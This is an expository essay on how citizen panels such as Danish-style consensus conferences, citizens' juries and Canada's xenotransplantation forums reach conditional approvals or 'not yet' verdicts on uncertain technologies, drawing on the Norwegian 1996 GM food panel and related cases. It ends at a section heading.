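# Conditional approval, moratoria and monitoring demands in lay panels' verdicts on uncertain technologies

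## What lay panels are and the four answers they can give

A lay panel is a small group of citizens without special expertise who question experts on a public issue, deliberate among themselves and give a joint verdict. Governments, parliaments and research bodies have convened such panels since the 1970s, often on new technologies such as food irradiation, gene therapy, genetically modified crops and nuclear waste disposal. The members come from all over society. Hendriks (2005) describes one panel that included an artist, a stockbroker, an engineer, a tarot reader and a furniture maker. They had to work through incomplete science and polarised partisan views before writing their report.

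When nobody can foresee what a technology will do, panels tend to avoid a plain yes or no. Some give conditional approval, which holds only while developers and regulators meet stated requirements. Others ask for a moratorium, which is meant to halt use temporarily while research or rule-making goes on.

### Three formats

Lay panels go by many names, and the same name can cover different procedures in different countries. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD survey, Česnulaitytė sorted 289 exercises commissioned by public authorities into twelve models, three of which recur in disputes over technology.

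| | Consensus conference | Citizens' jury | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The organiser picks the topic; the citizens write the questions | Project staff, with the sponsor and advisers | An advisory committee of people with differing views |
| Average number of people | 16 | 34 | 226 |
| Average meeting time | 4 days | 4.1 days | 1.6 days |
| What comes out | A report that the whole panel agrees on | Joint recommendations, by consensus or vote | A measure of how opinions changed |

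The averages are Česnulaitytė's, and the four days for the consensus conference seem to leave out preparation. The Danish Board of Technology, which invented the format, described its procedure in a text preserved in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*. The Board would write to, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults and pick 14 of those who wanted to take part, making the group as mixed as it could in age, gender, education, job and region. The 14 spent two weekends learning the subject, wrote the conference's main questions and helped to choose the experts. Česnulaitytė mentions only one preparatory weekend, but Perko (2025), in a critical account of the Danish model, also gives two.

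Three public days follow. On the first, 12 to 15 experts address the panel's questions. On the second, the panel and the audience ask the experts for clarification in the morning, and the panel then withdraws to write until late in the evening. On the third, the panel presents its report. The experts may correct errors of fact at that point but have no influence over the panel's opinions. The report then goes to members of Parliament with the experts' written contributions. The panel looks for wording that everyone can accept, and Perko stresses that agreement in this model does not come from a majority vote or negotiation.

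It is less clear how far the citizens set the question. *Consensus Conference*, a guide from Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, says that "The initiative lies with the citizens". *Between Consensus and Citizens* (Marris and Joly, 1999), a study of the first French conference, gives a more qualified picture: a management committee defines the subject, chooses who speaks at the preparatory weekends and draws up the list of experts from which the panel selects. A panel on genetically modified food can therefore ask anything about that subject, but the committee chose it.

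The citizens' jury leaves less for the panel to decide. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed it in the United States in 1971. Its members hear witnesses on a question set by the organiser, called the charge. A manual from UNU-CRIS, an institute of the United Nations University, describes the American practice. Staff draft the charge after consulting the sponsor, then revise it with an advisory committee of roughly 6 to 15 people who know the issue. Ideally, the charge contains no more than three questions. Witnesses often argue for opposing sides, and at least half of the scheduled time is reserved for jurors' questions. The jury seeks consensus and votes if it cannot reach one. The sponsor must then act on the report or explain why it disagrees, which the Danish Parliament never had to do.

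The Jefferson Center works with 15 to 24 people over three to five days. Australian and Canadian organisers later ran larger groups over several weekends, which partly explains the average of 34. In Canada, a similar format has also been called a citizen forum. The UNU-CRIS manual lets jurors decline to answer a charge question, or answer it differently, as long as they give detailed reasons. This leaves room for conditional verdicts even where the sponsor wants a yes or a no.

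A deliberative poll reports participants' opinions before and after discussion, with no joint verdict. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, pollsters first question a random, representative sample. They then send its members balanced briefing materials, invite them to a weekend of small-group discussion and sessions with competing experts, and ask the original questions again at the end. An advisory committee representing different points of view draws up the agenda and writes the briefing (Fishkin 2018). In a South Korean poll of 2011, the share of participants who thought their country should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent.

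A poll's main advantage is its large sample, since 14 people cannot statistically represent a nation. But participants can only answer the questions on the questionnaire, so a condition it leaves out will not appear in the result, however many people would have wanted it. Governments can still treat a poll as a verdict. In 2017 the Korean government convened 471 citizens for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming, and the government did.

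### Origin and spread

Consensus conferences began in Denmark. Parliament set up the Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage informed debate about technology and give members of Parliament independent advice, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. The Board adapted technology assessment, an American practice from the 1960s in which only experts deliberated, by adding citizens. Its first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. By 2002 it had held 22, on subjects including infertility, road pricing and the future of fishing.

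The Netherlands took up the format in 1993, Britain in 1994, and Norway and New Zealand in 1996. France, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada followed by the end of the decade. Marris and Joly count at least 19 conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999. Twelve were on genetic technologies, and 10 of those were on genetically modified organisms in food and farming. Britain held one on nuclear waste.

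Marris and Joly doubt that this reflected a sudden enthusiasm for public participation. Farmers first grew genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and many of the governments that then took up the consensus conference had shown little interest in anything like it before. In their reading, officials turned to it when the usual procedures could no longer contain a controversy. France is their main case. In November 1997 the French government announced a conference on modified crops in the same press release in which it authorised farmers to grow a modified maize. Environmental and farming groups called this a fait accompli. The government then organised the event in six months, while the Danish Board allows about twelve. The Danish Board had wanted citizens to assess a technology while its development could still be changed. A panel that meets when the product is already on sale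 can still ask for labels, but it has largely missed the chance to ask for a small first step.

The Danish government dissolved the Board as a public body in 2011. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation exercises, a private foundation has carried on its work, including the conferences.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

After hearing from good experts for several days, panels still have questions that no expert can answer. Distinguishing three ways of not knowing helps explain why.

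A household that buys a refrigerator in 1955 faces risk, uncertainty and ignorance. The motor may break down, and the shop's repair records show roughly how often that happens. This is risk, because both the outcome and its odds are known. The manufacturer may also go out of business and leave nobody to supply spare parts. This is uncertainty, because the buyer can foresee the outcome but has no way to work out its odds. The coolant is a CFC, one of a family of chemicals that scientists later found to be damaging the ozone layer. This is ignorance, because the buyer, the shop and the engineers had not thought of that outcome at all.

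*The politics of GM food* (1999), a briefing from the publicly funded British ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme, uses the same CFC example to set out these distinctions. It classifies what is known about a technology by whether there is some basis for probabilities and whether the outcomes are well defined. Risk, in the technical sense, requires both, and ignorance means both are missing. A fourth category, ambiguity, covers cases where there is some basis for probabilities but the outcomes are poorly defined, as when people cannot agree on what would count as harm to the countryside.

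Expert testimony works well on risk, because a witness with better data can give better odds. It often works on uncertainty too, when someone has run an experiment, or soon could, that turns unknown odds into known ones. But the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme researchers argue that some uncertainty has social and economic sources that more science may never settle. One example they give is the field trials of modified crops. Farmers in the trials had to follow demanding crop management rules, and nobody had systematically assessed how far ordinary farmers would depart from those rules or what would happen when they did.

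Testimony can also reduce ignorance. A witness may name an outcome that everyone else in the room had missed, and the panel can then treat it as an uncertainty and ask about it. A wider range of witnesses will catch more of these outcomes; the same researchers complain that Britain's official advisory committees on modified crops had included no ecologists. But some outcomes will always remain unidentified, and no witness can tell the panel how many, because the witness has not thought of them either.

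This is why the phrase "no evidence of harm", which covers only the harms that someone has looked for, reassures people less than the experts who use it expect. When researchers at Lancaster University ran focus groups on modified food in the 1990s, participants met such claims with scepticism and even derision. Many brought up the BSE epidemic in British cattle, where official reassurance had proved wrong. A Norwegian lay panel reached much the same position in 1996, concluding that medical guarantees about such food are impossible to give (National Committees for Research Ethics, *Fast Salmon and Technoburgers*, 1997).

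### Four answers and five conditions

A panel judging an uncertain technology can give four answers. It can say yes, which lets the technology in under existing rules. It can say yes with conditions, so that approval lapses if someone fails to meet them. It can say "not yet", which keeps the technology out until some finding or event, the exit condition, lets it in. Or it can say no, which rules the technology out whatever later research finds.

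Real verdicts fit these four answers fairly well. The Korean recommendation on the two reactors came close to a plain yes. The 1999 Danish panel on genetically modified food gave a yes with conditions. According to Participedia, its 14 members opposed a complete ban but wanted very strict regulation, efficient control and full information for consumers. The Norwegian panel of 1996 chose "not yet". A flat no is easiest to find where a panel objects to only one use of a technology. One Danish conference said employers should never require blood tests of job applicants, and Parliament banned the practice in 1992, partly because of the conference, according to Heierbacher.

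The two middle answers, conditional approval and "not yet", can look alike because both attach requirements. If nobody acts, a technology with conditional approval stays in use, while one that received a "not yet" stays out. But if a panel approves a technology on condition that a working inspection system exists first, and there is none, its answer is in effect "not yet" until there is.

Five conditions come up repeatedly. Staged introduction means that use grows in steps, each of which needs a fresh decision based on the last. Reversibility is the ability to stop a technology and undo its existing effects. Monitoring is planned observation after approval, tied to someone who can act on the findings. Labelling tells buyers what a product contains or how it was made, so that those who object can refuse it. Case-by-case approval requires the regulator to judge each product separately, so approval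 of a modified tomato does not extend to modified salmon.

These conditions do not all deal with ignorance equally well. Introducing a technology in stages, or keeping it reversible, can limit the damage from a harm that nobody foresaw. Monitoring does so only in part, because the observers have to decide what to look for. Labelling moves part of the decision from the regulator to the shopper. An Australian panel in 1999 evidently did not think that was enough, because it also asked for a public office to ensure that genetically modified food carried labels, and for a licence fee from the companies that sold it.

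A person who reviews an AI system's work can give the same four answers. In plan review, for example, the system proposes a plan and a human reviewer has to approve it before the system carries out any part of it. If people have tried similar plans before, the reviewer can ask how they went. If the results lie outside anyone's experience, the reviewer depends on explanations from a party that knows more about the matter. Citizens who judged modified food, new kinds of transplant and nuclear waste were in a similar position, which is the reason to expect their verdicts to bear on AI. This is an inference from an imperfect comparison. A lay panel has days or weeks and can call witnesses who disagree with one another, while a reviewer may have a few minutes and only the system that wrote the plan to question.

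## How a panel gets from unanswered questions to a conditional verdict

In 1996 Norwegian shops did not yet sell genetically modified food but seemed likely to start soon. Norwegians disagreed about genetic engineering, and so did the experts, who had done almost all of the public arguing. Two official bodies therefore chose modified food as the subject of the country's first consensus conference. One of them, the National Committees for Research Ethics, published the panel's report with the organisers' account of the event, so readers can follow the panel from its first questions to its verdict.

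### The Norwegian panel and its questions

On 30 May 1996 the organisers advertised for lay people in ten newspapers, and about 400 replied. Project staff removed the few applicants who did not count as lay, such as people with prominent posts in organisations with a stake in the matter. They sorted the remaining letters by age and gender and chose about forty, partly at random and partly by region, job and education. They and the organising committee then chose eight men and eight women aged 18 to 72, including a police officer, a cook, a builder and a school pupil. Many of the letters showed an interest in the subject, but few expressed very strong views.

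The members met for one weekend in August and another in September. They read a background memorandum, heard two lecturers (both from the organising committee) and spent much of the time writing questions, ending up with 30, many with sub-questions. They also told the staff what kinds of expertise they wanted to hear. The staff had a list of about 60 experts, found about 40 willing, and selected 15. Each expert received four to six questions about a fortnight ahead. Most questions, especially those about values, went to more than one expert, which gave the panel a chance to hear them disagree.

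The conference opened on Friday 18 October and followed the Danish timetable, with an extra day for writing. Several of the panel's questions reached the limits of what anyone knew. The table shows six of them, with the panel's summaries of the experts' answers.

| The panel's question | The answer, as the panel summarised it | What the panel did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the release of modified organisms irreversible? | In practice nobody can take a gene out again. Stopping its effect means destroying the organism and any offspring | Advised waiting, and gave ecologists' views more weight than those of bio-engineers |
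| How precise is the technique? | Engineers can isolate a gene precisely but insert it very imprecisely, so they cannot predict every unwanted effect | Asked basic researchers to concentrate on insertion |
| Have scientists had enough time to judge effects on coming generations? | Hard to tell, because the research is new | Asked for patience, and for more study of what happens in the body |
| Can scientists ask the "right" questions? | Probably, within the limits of knowledge, time and imagination | Asked scientists to take part in public debate |
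| Could marker genes spread resistance to antibiotics? | Experts broadly agreed that they might, and alternatives existed | Refused them |
| Who is responsible if harm occurs despite the controls? | Norwegian law makes whoever runs the activity liable for damage from a release, even without fault | Found the law apparently sufficient, but asked politicians to define its vaguer terms |

### What the panel did with the gaps

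The panel's response depended on the kind of question left unanswered. When more work seemed able to settle a question, such as the long-term effects of eating modified food, the panel asked for research and time. It wanted the focus of research to move from basic work to the deliberate release of modified organisms and its effects. It also wanted scientists in public institutions to have working conditions that allowed follow-up research on modified food.

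The panel asked for arrangements that would still be useful if unexpected harms turned up, because more research would not have helped with harms that nobody had thought to look for. It wanted Norway to keep approving modified foods case by case, having learned of American examples in which new approvals rested on earlier ones, with bad results, and it wanted the inspecting authorities to have enough money to do their work. It also wanted producers to label modified food "as far as possible", perhaps with a bar code or a number that shoppers could look up. The panel accepted that labeling every product at every link in the supply chain would cause problems, but warned against using the issue's complexity as an excuse to play down labeling.

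The panel reserved judgement where it thought it knew too little, but it thought it knew enough to refuse two uses outright. The first involved marker genes, which engineers insert alongside the gene they want so that they can tell which organisms have taken it up. Some markers make the organism resistant to an antibiotic, and the panel ruled these out because the experts broadly agreed on the danger and other markers would do the job. The panel also opposed genetic modification of animals for food production, saying that its present usefulness could not justify it, and raised the possibility that no amount of usefulness would.

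The panel gave its overall verdict at the start of the report, before any of the conditions. It saw no need for modified food in Norway, because ordinary food was satisfactory in choice, availability and quality, and it thought too many factors were uncertain. It then listed matters that would deserve attention if developments "nevertheless" moved towards modified food. Later, after the questions on health, it wrote that it had decided "for the time being to reserve our position". The conditions were therefore a fallback in case the politicians went ahead anyway, and someone who read only the list of recommendations could easily conclude that the panel had given conditional approval, when it had withheld approval for the time being.

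Although the panel found the present situation satisfactory, it thought modified food might be more nutritious or need fewer preservatives, and insect-resistant plants might need less spraying. But it could find no sign that researchers were giving priority to nutrition or preservatives, and it was uneasy that the companies developing the plants often also sold the sprays.

### The reasons panels give

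The simplest explanation for why such verdicts recur is that panels mean what they write. The Norwegian panel's reasons were that there was little need, much was unknown, and there was time to wait. If a technology offers people little that they lack, they lose little by waiting, and a modest doubt is enough to favor waiting. This reasoning may have moved the panel whether or not it is sound.

A volunteer panel in New Hampshire gave reasons much like the Norwegian ones. Its members spent five months on genetically modified food and questioned seven expert witnesses. In its findings, the Just Food Citizen Panel (2002) wrote that every expert had admitted being unable to quantify the potential harm, so the rapid spread of modified crops was "premature". It added that agriculture without genetic modification already provided enough safe and nutritious food. But American farmers were by then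 growing modified crops on 70 million acres, and the panel could hardly tell them to wait. It asked instead for a review and new licences for crops already in the fields, checks after approval, labels carrying a licence number and a ban on antibiotic-resistance markers.

The French panel of 1998 also wanted antibiotic markers kept out of modified plants. Marris and Joly note that the French organisers, fearing undue influence, had avoided reading the reports of earlier panels abroad or consulting people who had run them. The Norwegian panel's conclusion therefore did not reach the French panel through its organisers. Both panels probably reached it because they heard similar testimony on a point where experts agreed. This supports the view that what panels hear shapes what they ask for.

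But the reasons people give for a decision may not be what caused it. A better test would change the reasons and see whether the verdict changed too. The closest example is a British citizens' jury on editing human embryos, which met near Cambridge for four days in September 2022. British law forbids doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The jury had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which a government should consider changing the law to allow editing for serious genetic conditions. According to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022), 17 jurors said yes and 4 said no.

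Both of the main Norwegian reasons were much weaker here. Of the 21 jurors, 7 had a genetic condition, 9 were parents of someone who had one, and 5 were other close relatives, so the need was personal. There were also fewer unknowns, because the organisers asked the jury to assume that editing would one day make exactly the intended change every time, with no stray effects elsewhere in the DNA. They acknowledged that this was not true in 2022, but wanted the jurors to concentrate on ethical and social issues. One juror still asked the experts, "How can you be so certain?"

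The jurors still attached 15 recommendations to their approval. They wanted editing only where no alternative existed, a framework for deciding which conditions qualified, access through public health services, equal insurance for edited people, and protection for parents who declined. The organisers' summary of the 15 includes no request for a small first step or for long-term medical follow-up of edited children. This jury had to set biological surprises aside and asked for fairness, whereas panels that worried about such surprises asked for research and checks after approval. This suggests that a panel's conditions depend on which unknowns its organisers leave open.

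The jury is weak evidence for anything beyond that, because so much else was different. *Benefits and limitations of public participation in decisions about science* (2024) points out that recruiting only people with direct experience of genetic disease excluded other citizens, and that the organisers had fixed the question beforehand. The organisers were open about wanting to amplify the voices of patients, whom debates about science often leave out. Wellcome Connecting Science is part of the same legal entity as the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genome research centre, although the organisers appointed outside evaluators. In Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023), those evaluators identified time as the main constraint.

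GMWatch, a campaign site hostile to genetic engineering, rightly objected to the wording of a headline announcing that the jury had voted in favour of editing embryos. The jurors agreed that the government should consider changing the law, which falls well short of approving the technology. Some of them also could not support editing at present because of the inequalities that disabled people already face, an objection that no laboratory result would have resolved.

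### The task the organisers set

Panels may also give conditional answers because organisers ask for a consensus that only a conditional answer can supply. The Norwegian organisers listed "unanimous advice" as their first aim. The Danish Board of Technology's guidelines, which Marris and Joly quote, allow minority opinions only where members differ very widely.

Suppose that five members of a panel of 16 would allow a technology, five would refuse it, and six are unsure. They will never all sign a plain yes or no, but they may well all sign a list of strict requirements, because supporters can read it as a route to approval and opponents as a barrier. The members would then still disagree about what should happen, despite having agreed on the text. The French panel came close to showing such a disagreement openly. All of its members backed the requirements, which included labelling, liability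 for later harm and public research on ecological risks, but only "part of the panel" wanted a moratorium until the requirements were met. Marris and Joly think the scientists, Green politicians and campaigners who had urged a moratorium during the hearings probably encouraged this passage.

French organisers avoided the term "consensus conference" because in France it would have suggested manipulation, but the panel's facilitator reported giving essentially the same instructions as in Denmark. Before the event, nearly everyone with a stake in the French dispute expected a clear verdict for or against. Marris and Joly remark that looking at earlier conferences would have corrected this expectation, since their reports typically set out the conditions under which a technology should go ahead.

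The question a panel is asked can lead it to set conditions, just as the demand for agreement can. In 2001 the organisers of Canada's citizen forums on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, asked participants whether the country should proceed and "under what conditions". Anyone who answers a question like that will produce conditions. But the question does not determine how cautious they will be, and opinion in those forums moved towards waiting as the discussion went on.

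Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, examined five European exercises on agricultural biotechnology, from the Danish conference of 1987 to a British debate of 2003. He concluded that the organisers had assumed that the technology was progress and had turned deeper conflicts into questions of regulation. Participants could press governments on their regulation of modified crops but had little chance to ask why governments were promoting this kind of farming. If so, panels ask for regulations because that is what organisers let them discuss. Levidow acknowledges that he relied largely on other people's accounts of the events.

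The Norwegian panel only partly fits his argument. Its organisers set the broad theme but let the members choose the questions. The members did ask why genetic engineering was a topical research subject and whether it would help poor countries, and they rejected the idea that Norway needed genetically modified food. Even so, much of their report is about laws, inspection and labelling.

Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops helps test whether people talk in conditions only because they must agree on a single text. The government sponsored a nationwide consultation called *GM Nation?* before deciding whether to let farmers grow these crops commercially. According to the Open University, several hundred local meetings took place and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also ran ten "narrow-but-deep" discussion groups, which excluded anyone already involved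 in the controversy or well informed about it. Each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the consultation, and none had to write a joint verdict.

The official report nonetheless attributed conclusions much like a panel's to the general population. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes it as finding that people "would prefer caution", and that the technology should not go ahead without further trials, firm regulation, benefits to society as well as to producers, and trusted answers on health and the environment. So conditions can emerge without a rule that everyone must agree, although condensing many people's views into one sentence, as the report had to, is a task much like a panel's.

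Ipsos' *GM Food*, a survey taken outside the debate, is more telling. It describes interviews with 1,363 people across Britain in the summer of 2003. Of these, 85 per cent thought that too little was known about the long-term health effects of modified food, while between 44 and 56 per cent saw possible benefits for the environment, consumers or developing countries. Nearly four in five wanted regulators separate from government. Respondents already held the views from which a panel could form a conditional verdict, without days of testimony or an organiser steering them towards agreement, though survey respondents do tend to agree with statements put to them.

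The people who filled in the feedback forms answered individually, without that pressure, and had chosen to take part. GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* reports that 54 per cent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. Another 18 per cent would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination, 13 per cent wanted more research first, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. Lay panels seldom reject a whole technology outright, as the majority did here.

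These respondents were not typical of the population. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, independent evaluators with official access to the debate, called it innovative but flawed in important ways. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes an independent study that found the debate had exaggerated public opposition. The comparison cannot show how much of a panel's moderation comes from having to agree and how much from leaving out people who have already made up their minds.

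### Differences of outlook

A third explanation concerns who is judging. *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) compared citizen panels on genetically modified food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. It found that panels "almost always" made more precautionary recommendations than the "Promethean" outlook common among governing elites would suggest. That outlook is a confidence that human ingenuity will deal with whatever problems a technology brings.

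Dryzek and colleagues attribute the difference to structural causes. They think the gap could narrow where politics has absorbed ecological modernisation, the belief that environmental protection and economic growth can support each other, and they give Denmark as an example. This implies that governments favour new technology largely because they are held responsible for growth, and that they will listen to a panel's caution more readily if it does not seem to threaten growth.

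Other accounts give examples of such pressures. Levidow reports that in 1993 the European Commission described the whole agri-food industry as dependent on genetic modification. Marris and Joly write that the French government was under strong pressure from the Commission to approve modified crops and worried about an American complaint to the World Trade Organization. The cook and the police officer on the Norwegian panel would eat the food, but nobody would blame them for a lost investment or a trade dispute.

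This explanation plausibly accounts for why panels and governments disagree, but not for why panels set conditions, since a precautionary panel could simply refuse. It also rests on a single subject, modified food, which offered shoppers little noticeable benefit and arrived in Europe soon after the BSE scandal had damaged trust in official assurances. Panels on a technology with obvious benefits for their members might look less precautionary, as the embryo-editing jury did.

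Verdicts with different labels can also be close in substance. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a member of Parliament from France's governing party, organised the 1998 conference and held his own inquiry in parallel, taking evidence from more than 200 people. His report, submitted eight days after the panel's, favoured authorising modified crops but broadly supported most of the panel's recommendations. He and the panel had heard much of the same evidence, and they disagreed mainly about emphasis. By Marris and Joly's count, his report went directly against the panel's recommendations on two points: he wanted to ban only one type of antibiotic marker and to keep any citizens' commission separate from the expert one.

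### Group attitudes to unknown odds

The last explanation comes from laboratory experiments. Most people prefer to bet on a lottery with known odds than on one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, using "ambiguity" for what the previous section called uncertainty. If group discussion strengthened this aversion, panels would become cautious simply because they are groups.

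In *Group decisions under ambiguity*, Keck, Diecidue and Budescu (2014) had people make choices alone, alone after discussing them with two others, or jointly in groups of three. Groups were more likely than individuals to treat known and unknown odds alike, and so were people who chose alone after a discussion. Discussion reduced both the dislike of unknown odds and the preference for them. Keck and colleagues suggest that group members persuaded one another with good arguments.

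*Collective choices under ambiguity* (2017) describes an earlier experiment in which talking to another participant also made more people neutral toward unknown odds, but only when the experimenters paid them for persuading the other. Most of those who changed had previously sought out unknown odds or chosen inconsistently, and fewer had been averse to unknown odds.

The effect of a group on its members' aversion to imprecise odds may depend on discussion. In Brunette, Cabantous and Couture (2015), *Are individuals more risk and ambiguity averse in a group environment*, 60 students in Nancy made ten choices between a lottery with known odds and one with imprecise odds, both alone and in groups of three. Group members learned one another's choices but could not speak. They were more averse to imprecise odds in the group than alone. This effect seemed stronger when the group needed unanimity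 than when a majority was enough, but the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant.

Responsibility for other people seems to have a similar effect. In the experiment reported in *Collective Choices Under Ambiguity*, participants chose between an urn with a 45 per cent chance of a prize and one with an unknown chance. They chose alone or in groups of three, where one member sometimes decided for everyone. Most people's attitudes stayed the same across these settings, but taking responsibility for the others tended to make people more averse to the unknown odds.

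A lay panel combines these conditions. Its members talk for days, which should make them more neutral about unknown odds, but they also decide on behalf of a country, which should make them more cautious. The experiments don't show how these two effects combine. The bets in Nancy and with the two urns also only loosely resembled a panel's choice. The students knew what they could win, so they faced uncertainty but not ignorance, and they could not postpone the bet until someone had found out more about the odds. The Norwegian panel wanted to postpone, and even a group entirely neutral about unknown odds might do the same if it expected to learn something by waiting.

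The *GM Nation?* discussion groups show that such results generalise poorly. Their members were mostly uncertain at first and, according to GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, which reprints the official summary, more willing than participants in the open debate to accept that modified crops might bring benefits. As they learned more, their attitudes hardened. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reports the same finding. The Norwegian panel, by contrast, had cited European studies in which information made people's opinions more nuanced but no more or less sceptical. Discussion and information evidently do not always move people in the same direction, and the effect of the information is hard to separate from the effect of hearing it in a group.

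### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The Norwegian members had answered a newspaper advertisement, while a marketing agency recruited the French ones because the organisers feared that pressure groups would plant applicants. Both panels produced long lists of conditions and rejected antibiotic markers, so volunteering is probably not what makes panels ask for conditions. The two panels had similar instructions on seeking agreement but reached different overall answers, so the demand for consensus cannot determine whether a panel ends up at "yes, if" or "not yet". It does seem to help keep a flat no out of the report, and it may explain why reports contain so many requirements.

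The reasons that panels give are better at explaining which way they lean. Two of these reasons, little need and many unknowns, don't always occur together. Modified food in Norway combined both. Animal transplants promised to help patients who were short of donor organs, but the Canadian forums still moved towards waiting, so a cautious verdict doesn't require little need. It may require many unknowns, since the British jurors, who were told to assume a perfect technique, were the least cautious of the groups described here. But the British case differed in need, unknowns, membership and the question asked, so nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

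A precautionary outlook is harder still to separate from the reasons, because people with that outlook find reasons like these persuasive. To separate the two, an organiser would have to give officials and randomly chosen citizens the same witnesses and the same question, then compare their answers. Le Déaut's inquiry comes closest to this in the French case, but it came about through an accident of procedure and involved only one official. For the embryo question, the informative experiment would be a second jury, drawn from the general population, that heard about the errors editing still makes.

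## Verdicts that say "not yet"

The Norwegian panel of 1996 reserved its position on genetically modified food "for the time being". It thought that Norwegians had little need for the food and that scientists knew too little about it. More research could fill the gaps in knowledge but could hardly create a need, so a government that wanted to follow such advice would have to decide for itself when the reservation should end.

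### What a moratorium contains

Anyone who has to carry out a moratorium needs to know which activities stop, which may continue, how long the halt lasts and what would end it. Canadian and British panels in the early 2000s were fairly clear about what should stop and what could continue, but much vaguer about how the moratorium should end.

A new technology usually reaches the public in stages, and a panel can call for a halt at any of them. A pig kidney goes from animal experiments to trials in a few patients, then to ordinary hospital use. A modified crop goes from the greenhouse to field trials, then to commercial farms and shops. The Canadian verdict stopped animal transplants at the first trials in patients. Two British juries wanted to keep modified crops off commercial farms. None of these verdicts stopped research, which makes sense because lack of knowledge was a large part of the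 reason for waiting.

The reason for a moratorium might go away, but no finding would remove the reason for a ban, such as the belief that people have no right to breed animals for spare parts. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change the person's mind, although people's answers do not always fit their reasons. Some Canadians who answered "never" explained that researchers should spend longer on animal experiments first, which is a reason to wait.

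How a restriction ends determines who has to act. A ban stays until a legislature repeals it. A fixed-term moratorium lapses on its end date unless someone renews it, even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime. A moratorium with an exit condition stays until someone shows that the condition has been met. If nobody tries, or nobody can, it stays in force indefinitely, even though no one decided on a ban.

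### Canada's six forums

In 2001 Canada had too few human organs for transplant, and many patients died waiting. Scientists hoped to use pig organs, including organs from pigs bred with human genes to make rejection less likely. No Canadian doctor was yet putting animal organs into people, but a hospital or company could apply to Health Canada, the federal health ministry, to run a trial at any time. The trial could start if the ministry's scientists did not object within 30 days. No statute dealt specifically with such transplants.

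The main danger was infection. Pigs carry viruses, some in their own DNA, and transplant patients take drugs that weaken their immune systems. A pig virus that adapted to one patient might spread to people who had never agreed to the risk, so the patient's consent alone could not justify the transplant.

Health Canada paid the Canadian Public Health Association, a non-governmental body, to consult the public at arm's length from government. The association set up an advisory group of twelve, led by a heart-transplant doctor and the head of a federation of humane societies. Its main method was citizen forums, held in Saskatoon, Halifax, Vancouver, Toronto, Quebec City and Yellowknife. According to the association's *Animal-to-human transplantation* (2001), 107 people took part, in groups of 15 to 23. Before each forum, the organisers wrote to 2,500 randomly chosen households and picked about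 20 of those who replied, aiming for a balance of age, sex, language, occupation and place.

Each forum lasted two and a half days, and panellists had about eight hours of reading beforehand. On the first evening they watched a television documentary about animal transplants. The next day they questioned specialists in transplantation, infectious disease, law, ethics and animal welfare, and in most places someone who had received a transplant. Recipients said, among other things, that patients may need protecting from their own desperation. On the last day the panellists met without the experts, stated their positions, split into groups to work out reasons and conditions, and then each gave a final answer. Nobody asked them for a joint verdict, so the need to agree on wording cannot explain the conditions they attached.

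The organisers decided only after the third forum to record opinions on the first evening as well. The table gives the number of people holding each position for the three later forums (Toronto, Quebec City and Yellowknife) and for all six.

| Position | Three forums, first evening | Three forums, after the experts | Three forums, at the end | All six, after the experts | All six, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
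| Yes, without conditions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Yes, with conditions | 27 | 25 | 27 | 47 | 49 |
| Not now, but possibly later | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Never | 11 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| Unsure, no answer or left early | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 55 | 55 | 107 | 107 |

The advisory group described a "dramatic shift towards not proceeding" as panellists learned more. It was comparing the first evening in three forums, when 55 per cent said yes in some form, with the last day in all six, when 46 per cent did, so the two groups were partly different people. Among the 55 panellists whose opinions the organisers recorded throughout, support fell only from 30 to 27, while opposition rose from 15 to 27. Most of the net change came from people who had been undecided on the first evening.

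Among the same 55 people, the number answering "not now" rose from 4 to 12 after the day with the experts, then fell to 5 after the panellists' own discussion, while "never" doubled over the weekend. In the three earlier forums, "not now" instead grew on the last day, from 9 to 15. Panellists answered anonymously on the first evening, but on the last day they answered in the session, where staff wrote their answers on flip charts, so some may have gone along with the people around them.

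A second comparison comes from a telephone survey of 1,519 randomly chosen adults, 70 per cent of whom said they knew little or nothing about animal transplants. Of the whole sample, 65 per cent said Canada should proceed, 24 per cent said it should not and the rest were unsure. The survey allowed no conditional answers, so its results are hard to compare with the forum positions. But 73 panellists also filled in a written version after their forums, with the same choice of yes or no, and 42 per cent said yes and 55 per cent no. Of these panellists, 62 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 per cent of the telephone sample.

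This is fairly good evidence that people who have studied the subject are more cautious about it, but it is not conclusive. The panellists were volunteers, a third did not return the form, and they were more educated than the telephone sample. Education probably does not explain the difference, though, because in the association's written surveys 43 per cent of people with doctorates favoured going ahead, compared with 26 per cent of people without degrees.

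### What the panellists wanted first

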